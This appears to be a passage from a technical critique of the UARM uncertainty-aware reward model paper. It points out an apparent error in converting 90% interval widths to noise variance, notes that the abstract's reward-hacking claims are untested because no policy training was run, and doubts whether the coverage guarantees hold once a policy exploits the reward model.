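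The conversion from width to noise also seems to be wrong. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, 1.645 on each side of the mean. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and makes the noise variance four times too large. If the average true noise variance is more than a quarter of the group's variance, the signal falls to zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

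The UARM paper's experiments include no policy training, although its abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. The experiments test how well the reward model predicts ratings for the half of the test responses it is most confident about. On that half, UARM explains 54.3% of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier method. The figures are 79.4% against 77.0% for UltraFeedback and 98.5% against 95.5% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Part of the difference may come from which responses are tested, since each method is scored on its own most confident half.

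Better predictions on these datasets may not carry over to policy training. The 90% coverage guarantee applies to responses like those in the held-out set, and a policy learning to exploit the reward model soon writes responses unlike them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recalibrating the intervals during training. Their proof that the intervals are also accurate for individual responses assumes each response's ratings have a single peak, which excludes the divisive responses that a mixture of Gaussians is meant to represent.
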